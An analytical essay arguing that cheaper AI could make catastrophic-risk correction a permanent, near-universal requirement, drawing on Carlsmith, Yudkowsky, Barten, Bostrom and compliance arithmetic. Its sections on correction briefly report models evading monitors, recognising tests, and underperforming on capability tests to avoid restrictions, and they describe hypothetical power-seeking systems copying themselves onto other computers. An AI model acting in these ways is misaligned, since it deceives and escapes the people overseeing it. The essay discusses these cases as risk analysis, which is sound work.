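# Why cheaper AI could turn a one-time safety correction into a permanent global requirement

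## What it means to correct AI risk, and who has to do it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI kills very large numbers of people or permanently takes control of the future away from humans. If a given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper, more organisations can reach it, and eventually perhaps individuals can too. This spread is called capability diffusion. If an unsafe system at that level could cause a catastrophe, everyone who reaches it has to be safe for as long as the capability exists, or somebody has to be able to stop those who are not. Contrary to the assumption behind many arguments about AI risk, the danger would then not be over once the leading developers had found and fixed the dangerous behaviour.

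Here, correction means anything developers or society do to notice and fix dangerous AI behaviour before it leads to a permanent catastrophe. How much a correction achieves depends partly on how people build and distribute AI systems.

### Training, running and releasing a model

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can handle many kinds of task, such as writing software or summarising research. Its rules are learned in training rather than written by hand. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until its outputs fit a huge number of examples. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They put the cost of developing a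 leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Inference needs far fewer chips than training, so an actor who could never afford to train a model may still be able to run a copy of one.

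Whether that actor can get a copy depends on the developer. Some companies keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights after publication, and that users can strip out the safeguards more easily than they could on a private model. A company that hosts its own model can fix it for every user at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot make sure that people who hold copies will install a fix.

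The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time. As better models appear, a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any less capable, so if its abilities were dangerous when it led, they are still dangerous afterward.

AI can do harm through misalignment or misuse. Misalignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. For example, in an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in the training conditions. Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to do harm, and the system itself may work as designed. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out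 that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The categories overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021) set out the worry about misalignment as a chain of premises and put a probability on each in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It uses a model of the world to choose actions that will achieve its objectives, and that model covers what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

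All six premises use the date 2070, which Carlsmith chose so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last column shows the running product.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
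| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
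| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

The result was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. He considers all these numbers uncertain, and using low-end and then high-end values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%. The estimate excludes misuse because he counts only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that neither their designers nor their users meant them to have.

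Carlsmith argues that a system would do this because power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a faulty objective will often have a reason to acquire some. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the idea fail to establish a version strong enough to support the conclusion. If that criticism is right, the third and fourth premises lose much of their support, and the case for worrying about cheap AI would have to depend more on misuse.

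### Where correction enters

Correction matters most between premise 4, a trillion dollars of damage, and premise 5, the end of human control. That much damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, as Carlsmith notes, and is still far short of humans losing control. If it happens, he gives a 60% chance that humans stay in control.

The 60% includes both futures in which people have removed the danger for good and futures in which they have only held it off until 2070. Carlsmith says that a later date would raise his numbers. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint, that the report focuses on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this framing may lower everyone's estimates. The complaint has some merit here, because a world that has survived several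 failures has avoided catastrophe but may still be far from a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith defines correction as people noticing that an AI system has started to gain power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting or keeping that power. Sometimes this is easy, as when a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is harder once a system has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers and copied itself there.

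He expects some easy cases to come early, because weaker systems misbehave more clumsily and people catch them. He calls these incidents "warning shots". They count against premise 4, since the trillion-dollar failure may never happen if people learn from small ones. But he gives several reasons not to rely on warning shots.

A repair may change only a system's visible behaviour. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies that get caught. Bengio and colleagues report something similar from experiments on models that evade oversight, where penalties can lead to outputs that the monitor misses but that still don't do the intended task.

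More capable systems can also better predict which attempts people will detect, so the warnings may stop even if the underlying problem remains. There is some evidence for this. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Both results make a clean test record less reassuring, though neither shows a system waiting for a chance to take power.

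Some people see the warning and carry on because they think the risk is small or the reward is large. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem. He admits the comparison is loose, since harm from AI could come faster and be easier to trace to its source.

A system that gets past all this still has to win a competition for power. It would need things like money, computing power, secrecy, and people or machines to act for it, and its opponents can contest every one of these. By then they would probably have better defences than today's, some of them run by AI systems that behave as intended, so Carlsmith does not assume the system would succeed. He also considers the possibility that many misaligned systems with different aims could compete and trade among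 themselves and still leave humans with no say. In that case, shutting down the most powerful one would not solve the problem.

Large failures would also set off what he calls corrective feedback loops, in which companies recall products, legislators write rules, and governments sign agreements or ban some systems. There are loose precedents. Nuclear accidents helped shrink nuclear power in several countries, nuclear weapons have spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely left human cloning alone. He thinks such responses could well be enough.

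Corrections could also come too late if AI capabilities rise very quickly. They could also fail because safety may take extra money and time or make a system less capable. Researchers call this burden the alignment tax, and a developer who accepts it can lose ground to one who does not. Carlsmith's condition for a good outcome is that people manage "to correct the problem, and to prevent it from re-arising". Prevention is much more demanding, and he says it will probably require progress on at least one of the underlying causes: the technical difficulty of alignment, the incentives to deploy systems despite the risk, and the number of actors able to take that risk.

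### The number of relevant actors

Carlsmith argues that once some actors can build APS systems, more and more others will gain the ability over time unless somebody actively prevents it. One developer may be overconfident about its own system, another may care more about profit than about harm to strangers, and a third may work in a country with weak regulation and little legal liability. Even if most are careful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who is not.

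Carlsmith notes that the inference depends on safety requiring deliberate caution. If alignment turns out to be easy, so that ordinary methods produce safe systems by default, careless developers will build safe systems too and their number will hardly matter. If safety does require caution, developers who skimp on it might also advance faster, leaving the least careful developers with the strongest systems, although he adds that responsible developers may have better access to talent and resources. Other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, face similar pressures without racing to the bottom on safety, and he regards how far AI will resemble them as an empirical question.

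His discussion does not cover the growth in numbers after 2070, or what happens when newcomers arrive long after the leaders have solved the problem for themselves.

### What "the problem was corrected" can mean

People who say that society will correct the problem may mean different things. In the narrowest sense, a developer corrects one system, for example by retraining a model after noticing that it deceived its testers. This protects that model's users but doesn't fix a rival's model with the same fault. If the developer had already published the weights, the faulty version may also keep running on other people's machines.

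A larger achievement is for the leading developers to change their practice, and there are signs of this already. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts remain voluntary, and safeguards vary widely between developers. Even if all 12 companies got everything right, a thirteenth could reach the same capability some years later, at lower cost, without adopting any of their safety practices.

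In the broadest sense, correcting AI risk means that nobody can cause a catastrophe any longer. This could happen if every capable actor follows a safe method, if someone reliably stops those who don't, or if defences become good enough that a dangerous system could not cause one even if released. The correction also has to cover misuse, because a perfected alignment method would help a careless developer keep control of a system but would not stop someone from deliberately using an obedient system to cause harm.

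Carlsmith draws a similar line in a later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He counts the problem as solved once someone has built superintelligent AI agents (vastly better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task), can safely gain their main benefits, and has so far avoided losing control to rogue AI. He says explicitly that this does not imply safety permanently, or even for the next few decades, and it does not require the solver to keep pace with extremely incautious rivals. One developer could solve the problem while a rogue system is already loose, or while more reckless developers hold too much of the world's power for the solver to restrain them.

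He is comfortable with this limited definition because he thinks demanding perpetual security tries to control the future too tightly, and that anyone who solves the problem in his sense would have safe superintelligent help with later problems, including other people's unsafe systems. He adds that nearly everyone has a reason to avoid losing control of their own AI, so some reckless developers might accept better information or a ready-made safety technique.

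Those may be good reasons to hope that success among the leaders would spread. But the spread needs its own causes and has to continue as new actors arrive. If one developer fixes its system, or even if every leading developer changes its practice, someone else may still be able to cause the catastrophe.

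## The argument that one correction is not enough

The case for doubting that success among the leading developers would end the danger has four premises and a conclusion.

1. At some level of capability, an AI system that is misaligned or misused can cause a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover.
2. The cost of reaching that level keeps falling, so more and more actors can reach it.
3. Some of those actors will be careless or hostile.
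4. Safe AI systems that other people built earlier will not stop the careless and hostile actors from causing the catastrophe.
5. So, to avoid the catastrophe, nearly every capable actor must follow a safety rule for as long as the capability exists, or some power must be able to stop those who do not.

By the time hundreds of firms can build a system that only the richest company can build today, the richest company will have a stronger one. If the stronger systems protect everyone from the older ones, premise 4 is false and the conclusion does not follow, however cheap those older systems become.

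The conclusion does not specify the safety rule. The rule might require developers to use a particular alignment method or forbid them to train certain systems.

### A deadline that restraint only delays

Most of the argument already appears in two items of *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2022) numbered list of reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work.

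In item 4 he argues that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips AI developers use, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by weaker actors with smaller and smaller fractions of the world's computing power. He gives no calculation for either number, so they are best taken as a guess about how fast the capability would spread.

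Anyone trying to solve alignment therefore has a deadline. Even if all the powerful actors hold back together, Yudkowsky writes, that "just delays this time limit" unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the price of a dangerous system halves every year, and that everyone who can spend more than a thousandth of the leader's budget agrees not to build one. Even if nobody cheats, after ten years the price has fallen by a factor of about a thousand, and the richest actor outside the agreement can afford it. The signatories could bring in smaller actors, but each time they halve the spending threshold, they gain only one more year and have more parties to watch.

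Ten years could still be very valuable. Yudkowsky says that people could solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries, but that they will have neither. Even without the deadline, the first attempt to run a system capable of killing everyone would have to succeed, because nobody gets a second one. He thinks either difficulty alone would be a terrible threat by historical standards.

In item 5, he argues that building only weak, harmless systems is not enough. A sponge is harmless too, he remarks, but owning one does not prevent a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first people with an aligned AGI must use it to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one, which he calls a pivotal act.

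*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records the views of eight team members on each item in the list, and items 4 and 5 were among the most controversial. One member agreed that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult but thought that Western AI labs could cooperate, and that this could buy time or even be enough to end the period of acute risk. Another pointed out that extreme things can happen in global politics when circumstances are extreme enough. Two accepted item 5, at least if item 4 holds, while another replied that people could use narrow AI systems to help them cooperate.

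What Yudkowsky says is compatible with a few labs agreeing to gain time, but not with their ending the period of acute risk. Anyone who expects them to end it has to explain why the actors outside their agreement would stay harmless afterward. The suggestion about narrow AI is at least the beginning of an explanation, since it gives the labs something to do with the time.

### Barten's three ways out

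In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, Otto Barten (2023) states the strongest form of the requirement, which is that humanity is safe only if nobody can ever build a powerful unaligned AI. He is writing about takeover by an AI system and says the point may not apply to other risks.

Barten sees three ways to meet the requirement. The first is Yudkowsky's pivotal act, such as an aligned system destroying all the world's GPUs, although Barten adds that the system might have to keep doing so indefinitely because people could build new ones. The second is lasting regulation, meaning any arrangement that can limit any actor's access to advanced AI for any period. The third is that defence beats offence, and aligned superintelligences keep protecting people from unaligned ones.

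The three solutions overlap. A pivotal act by a government would be an extreme and illegal kind of regulation, and governments might use aligned AI to enforce ordinary, legal limits on hardware. Some regulation might help defenders stay ahead. Barten accepts that there may be other solutions or hybrids, and he thinks all three of his are difficult. He favours regulation, though he gives no probabilities, because he expects offence to beat defence and thinks governments are more likely to coordinate in time than developers are to align a superintelligence and have it carry out a successful pivotal act.

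Barten also concludes that people who want to reduce existential risk should work on regulation. Barten's reasoning is that even if researchers solve alignment, governments will still have to keep advanced AI away from everyone who would run it unsafely, which is nearly everyone, unless someone carries out a pivotal act. A government that can do this can also shut out the leading labs, and if it keeps doing so, the danger is gone without anyone having solved alignment.

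The step from "nearly everyone" to "everyone" is weaker than it looks, because the leading labs and their home governments have an obvious interest in enforcing a rule against latecomers and much less interest in enforcing one against themselves. Barten's claim that aligning an AGI without a pivotal act "would not reduce existential risk" is also too strong. The leaders reach the dangerous level first, and for some time theirs may be the only systems that could cause the catastrophe. Making those systems safe would remove that part of the risk, even if it did nothing about the rest. A commenter on the post goes further and argues that aligned AI with a head start could grow too powerful for any latecomer to threaten.

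### Why the least cautious actor decides

Premise 3 can hold even if everyone means well. If several people can each take an action that would affect everyone, and each will take it only if she thinks it would do more good than harm, the action will happen too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and call it the unilateralist's curse.

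In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of the action. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error that averages zero, so no agent is biased. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent will wrongly judge the action worthwhile about 16% of the time. If any agent can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents and about 97% with twenty.

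One person with an unusually high estimate of an action's value is enough for it to happen. The highest estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group, even though the group's average judgment improves as it grows. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few could do little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

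For AI, the action might be training a powerful new system or publishing its weights. Developers differ from the agents in the model in two ways. They expect to profit, so some may go ahead even if they suspect the action is bad for the world. They also read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the curse.

A group can escape the unilateralist's curse if its members agree to defer to a majority vote or an existing law. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused work on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until they met to discuss its safety at Asilomar the following February. An agent who cannot talk to the others can still adjust by asking how good the action would look if everyone else had judged it less favourably. Under one set of assumptions in Bostrom and colleagues' paper, each of four agents should act only if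 the estimated benefit exceeds 1, rather than 0. National law helps less when the actors are in different countries, because the country that views the action most favourably is the most likely to permit it.

All these remedies need the members' cooperation, which brings back the curse in another form. A single member can spoil a plan that needs everyone's cooperation, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. A safety rule that every capable actor must follow is such a plan.

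Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters who ignored the majority, and that some whistleblowers would have stayed silent if they had deferred to their peers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to reject the general advice to conform. The objection is a good one for science or journalism, but it is weaker for actions that could end in an unrecoverable catastrophe, because a historical record can contain only the gambles that people survived.

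Some actors do want the catastrophe. Nielsen's (2025) talk on artificial superintelligence, *ASI existential risk*, uses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as its main example. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated people in their twenties and thirties. After it failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people.

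The cult's attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, far fewer than its leaders wanted. The case is evidence that some groups have hostile intent and that incompetence often defeats it. Nielsen worries that superintelligent AI would give such groups the competence they lack. An aligned system may refuse to help them, but he expects others to build systems that will not refuse, and once those are widespread, the alignment of any single system makes little difference. He connects this to Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that some technologies would leave the world vulnerable to devastation by small groups.

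### The arithmetic of non-compliance

A simple model shows how demanding "nearly every actor" is. Let N be the number of actors who can reach the dangerous level and c the compliance share, the fraction of them who follow the safety rule. The number of non-compliers is then N(1 − c). Let p be the chance that any one non-complier causes the catastrophe in a given year. If the non-compliers act independently, the probability that all of them get through the year without causing it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N(1 − c) times. The yearly hazard, the chance of catastrophe in a year if none has happened yet, is what remains:

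yearly hazard = 1 − (1 − p)^(N(1 − c)) ≈ N(1 − c)p

The approximation on the right works as long as the result is small. For survival over y years, the exponent becomes N(1 − c)y.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a model of the same form to estimate how long civilisations last once many people can engineer a deadly microbe. The model includes only actors who have the means to end civilisation, who correspond to the non-compliers here. The median survival time is about 0.7 divided by the product of p and the number of these actors.

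With five non-compliers and p at 1%, the yearly hazard is about 4.9%, and the chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99 to the power of 250, or about 8%. The chance of survival falls below 50% after about 14 years.

If society accepts a yearly hazard of 0.1%, it has about a 95% chance of getting through 50 years safely. With p still at 1%, that hazard allows an average of only 0.1 non-compliers in any year. Five actors could meet this target if only one of them broke the rule, in one year out of ten, which amounts to 98% compliance. With 5,000 actors, the target requires 99.998% compliance. The table also shows the result if compliance stays at 90% while the number of actors grows.

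| Capable actors | Non-compliers at 90% compliance | Chance of surviving 50 years at 90% compliance | Compliance needed for a 0.1% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 78% | 98% |
| 50 | 5 | 8% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 50 | less than 1 in a billion | 99.98% |
| 5,000 | 500 | practically zero | 99.998% |

A rule that works tolerably well for five companies fails for 500, even if the newcomers are just as law-abiding as the first five. This is the main reason falling costs matter to the argument.

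Nobody has measured p, and the 1% is only an illustration. If p were 0.01%, five non-compliers would leave a 97.5% chance of surviving 50 years, and someone could reasonably decide that other problems were more urgent. But 5,000 non-compliers at the same p would produce a yearly hazard of about 39%. The more capable actors there are, the less dangerous each has to be for the argument to hold.

To estimate the number of actors realistically, Sotos counted people with relevant skills. Between 2008 and 2015, more than 1.5 million people wrote scientific articles on genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 of them wrote at least five. He suggests that a few innovations might quickly give 10,000 people the ability to end civilisation, not that everyone he counted could do it. If a million people had that ability, keeping the total risk to 1% over ten years would require each person's yearly chance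 of causing the catastrophe to be below one in a billion. He doubts that human nature allows a chance that low.

### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that non-compliers fail independently. If they all ran copies of one flawed model, they might all fail in the same year or not at all. Five non-compliers whose failures always coincided would create a yearly hazard of 1% rather than 4.9%, and the chance of surviving 50 years would be about 61%. The hazard therefore depends on how the capability in premise 2 spreads, because newcomers who copy a few existing systems will share many faults, while those who train their own will add new ones. Compliance may not be independent either. Because of the alignment tax, one developer's defection can push its competitors to follow, so c could fall quickly.

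The formula also gives every non-complier the same p, although the careless and hostile actors of premise 3 differ greatly. Suppose that of five non-compliers, four are harmless and one has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe each year. The average is still 1%, and the chance of surviving 50 years barely changes, from 8.1% to 7.7%. But the policy problem changes, because stopping that one actor would remove all the risk. In the extreme case, an actor acquires the capability in order to use it. In Sotos's model, such an actor has a p of 1, and civilisation ends at once.

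Sotos writes that spreading p around the same average always makes survival less likely. This is true if p differs between actors, but not if they all share a p that nobody knows. Suppose there is an equal chance that all non-compliers have a p of 2% or that all have a p of zero. The average is still 1%, but the chance that five non-compliers leave the world intact for 50 years rises to about 50%, almost entirely because there may never have been any danger. The 8% is therefore not a forecast for people who are unsure of the premises.

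The worked example holds N constant, which understates the risk if premise 2 is true. Sotos derives a correction for growth in N. If the number of non-compliers starts at five and doubles every two years, the correction shortens the time until survival becomes less likely than not from 14 years to about 5.

Finally, the model doesn't account for people learning from experience. Sotos leaves out the effect of near misses, whereas Carlsmith expects people to respond to early failures. Nielsen considers such learning the best reply to his own argument. People usually allow a new technology and deal with its problems as they appear, and for every case like leaded petrol or asbestos there are thousands in which existing institutions coped. In the model, such responses would raise c or lower p over the years.

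Nielsen thinks the approach will work in the short term but is much harder to defend later, because it depends on AI improving slowly enough for institutions to keep up. As an example of experts failing to foresee a sudden change, he cites Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The anecdote shows that such surprises happen, but it doesn't show how likely another one is.

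Better defences would also lower p, since an attack that used to succeed might now fail. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that they will not lower it enough. Sotos gives some reasons to believe this about engineered microbes. Each kind of attack may need its own defence, and even after that defence is invented, somebody has to detect the outbreak, then manufacture the remedy and distribute it before the disease takes hold. It is unclear how far these reasons apply to attacks by AI systems, especially if the defenders have better AI than the attackers.

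### How long "permanent" is

With a constant yearly hazard of 0.1%, the chance of survival is about 95% over 50 years and 37% over a thousand years, and it approaches zero over unlimited time.

The chance of surviving forever is the product of the chances of surviving each year. If no single year brings certain catastrophe, this product stays above zero only when the yearly hazards add up to a finite number. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the continuous version, in which the probability of long-run survival is e raised to minus the total hazard over all time. A constant hazard, however small, has an infinite total, so long-run survival has probability zero. But if the hazard starts at 1% and halves every year, the total is 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, or 2%. The chance of the catastrophe ever happening is then about 2%, and half of that risk is over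 after the first year.

It isn't enough for the yearly hazard to approach zero. If it is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit, and catastrophe is eventually certain. But it would take around 10^30 years for the chance of survival to fall to 50%. Whether the total is finite is therefore a useful test of an argument about permanent safety, but a poor guide to how much to worry about this century.

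A one-time correction would be enough if AI were only a transition risk, meaning a single period of danger that then ends. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* plots the probability of survival against time. A transition risk makes the curve drop once, at the moment of danger, while a constant risk makes it decline exponentially without end. Yudkowsky's first critical try is a transition risk, and people who expect the danger to be over once the leaders have solved alignment are treating all AI risk as a transition risk. If premises 2 to 4 are right, the curve does drop at the first critical try, but it then keeps declining, and the decline gets steeper as more actors arrive.

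Assuming a constant hazard can also lead to overconfidence. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, criticises a model in which the risk of extinction never falls below 1 in 10,000 per year. Under that model, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10^-43, which effectively assumes that a long-lived technological civilisation is impossible. Nobody knows enough to be that certain. The hazard might fall because defences improve, because people stop wanting to build the dangerous systems, or for some reason nobody has thought of yet.

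So "permanent" in the conclusion means "until the hazard falls for some other reason". Near-universal compliance, or a power that can prevent defection, has to last only until then. The requirement lasts twenty years if effective defences take that long to arrive, and it never ends if nothing else ever reduces the hazard.

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one general reason to expect the hazard to fall. They argue that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption to reduce risk. Under their assumptions, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls, in some cases fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. But in their model, a single planner chooses safety policy for the whole of civilisation. With cheap AI, no such planner exists, and a rich majority's willingness to pay for safety does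 not make a hostile group more careful. Their result helps only if the majority can spend its money on defences that work or on stopping the group.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines the general hypothesis that humanity is passing through a dangerous period that will be followed by a much safer one. He argues that the hypothesis is probably false, and that without it, high estimates of present risk cannot make reducing that risk overwhelmingly important. If the danger never subsides, preventing a catastrophe this year mostly extends the time until a later one.

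Stopping technological progress does not by itself avoid the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology stays forever at a level with any hazard, catastrophe is eventually certain, and they use this to argue against slowing all technology. A halt to AI would have this defect if it came after dangerous systems were in circulation, but a halt before anyone could build one would avoid it for as long as the halt also held back the improvements in chips and algorithms that make such systems cheaper.

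## How a fixed level of AI capability gets cheaper

Premise 2 of the argument is that the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes price falls like this to cheaper chips and better algorithms. From 2006 to 2021, the number of operations that AI chips could perform per dollar doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet about every nine months. Over four years, these rates would cut the cost per operation about 4-fold and the number of operations needed about 40-fold. Together, they would cut the total cost about 160-fold, which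 is close to the 200-fold fall in price.

Language models have become cheaper to train too. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it had matched GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. Such savings let more actors build models with an existing level of capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let the biggest spenders build more capable models than before, which is the performance effect.

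Chips improve more slowly than algorithms, and their price can rise for a while. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices might be trending up, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. For anyone renting chips, higher prices would offset some of the savings from better algorithms.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

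As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If those rates held for three years, it would fall by a factor of between 27 and 216,000.

The low figure comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and others, which covered 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between about 3 and 4, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is this same result and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

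The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and gives a range of 16× to 60× per year. The estimate includes post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. During this period developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reaching a given capability with such a model costs less in training, but each use costs more, which offsets part of the saving.

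MIRI's estimate also depends on its choice of models, because it uses a line through those that had reached each capability level with the least training compute so far. This suits the question of diffusion, since a newcomer would presumably copy the known recipe that needs the least compute. But it also favours models that look compute-efficient for some other reason, for instance because their developers tuned them to the tests.

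*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to score the capability of 179 models on a single scale. The compute needed for a given score fell about 6-fold a year among the most capable models at each date, and about 9-fold a year among the models with the most efficient methods at each date.

Even these figures are shaky, and the reason is in the formula. Let k be the rise in capability score for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and let Δb be the yearly rise in score that better methods would bring if compute stayed the same. Then

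yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability = exp(Δb / k)

With Ho and colleagues' central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the yearly fall is a factor of about 6. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation shared a training recipe but differed in size. LLaMA 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly fall by a factor of about 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of about 20. A lower k gives a larger fall because, if extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

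How much progress researchers attribute to better algorithms can also depend on the performance level they choose. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. If the target is hard, early models might need so much more compute that algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

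For a newcomer today, the right figure is probably somewhere between 3 and 60, which is a wide range. 3 is probably too low because it leaves out post-training, and 60 is probably too high because of how MIRI's method selects models.

### From a data centre to one chip

Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP to train today, and a consumer chip performs 10^14 FLOP per second. Running all year, the chip performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The compute required would have to fall by a factor of about 32,000 before one person with one chip could train an equally capable model in a year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, this takes ln(32,000)/ln(r) years.

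| Yearly fall in compute needed | One chip, no better hardware | One chip, hardware doubling every two years | 100 chips, no better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9.4 years | 7.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 6× | 5.8 years | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 10× | 4.5 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 60× | 2.5 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more than the hardware, and it also affects how long an agreement among the largest spenders could last. In the earlier example, where prices halved every year, an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget could afford the dangerous system after ten years. If prices fell by a factor of 3 each year, that would take a little over six years, and by a factor of 60, less than two.

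These dates depend on the optimistic assumptions that the chip runs at full speed for a year and that the model fits in its memory. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around a terabyte, while a consumer chip typically has tens of gigabytes of memory. Better methods would therefore have to produce much smaller models as well as use fewer operations.

A 32,000-fold fall is also a lot to expect, since it exceeds the entire gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho and others estimated for 2012 to 2023. There is some doubt about how much of that gain was available to people with small budgets.

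### Savings that need a large budget

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, reduced the compute needed at small scale by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to a factor of about 76.

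Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolating this trend to the larger training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, they could account for an efficiency gain of roughly 3,400-fold. The switch to transformers and a corrected rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more as training compute grows.

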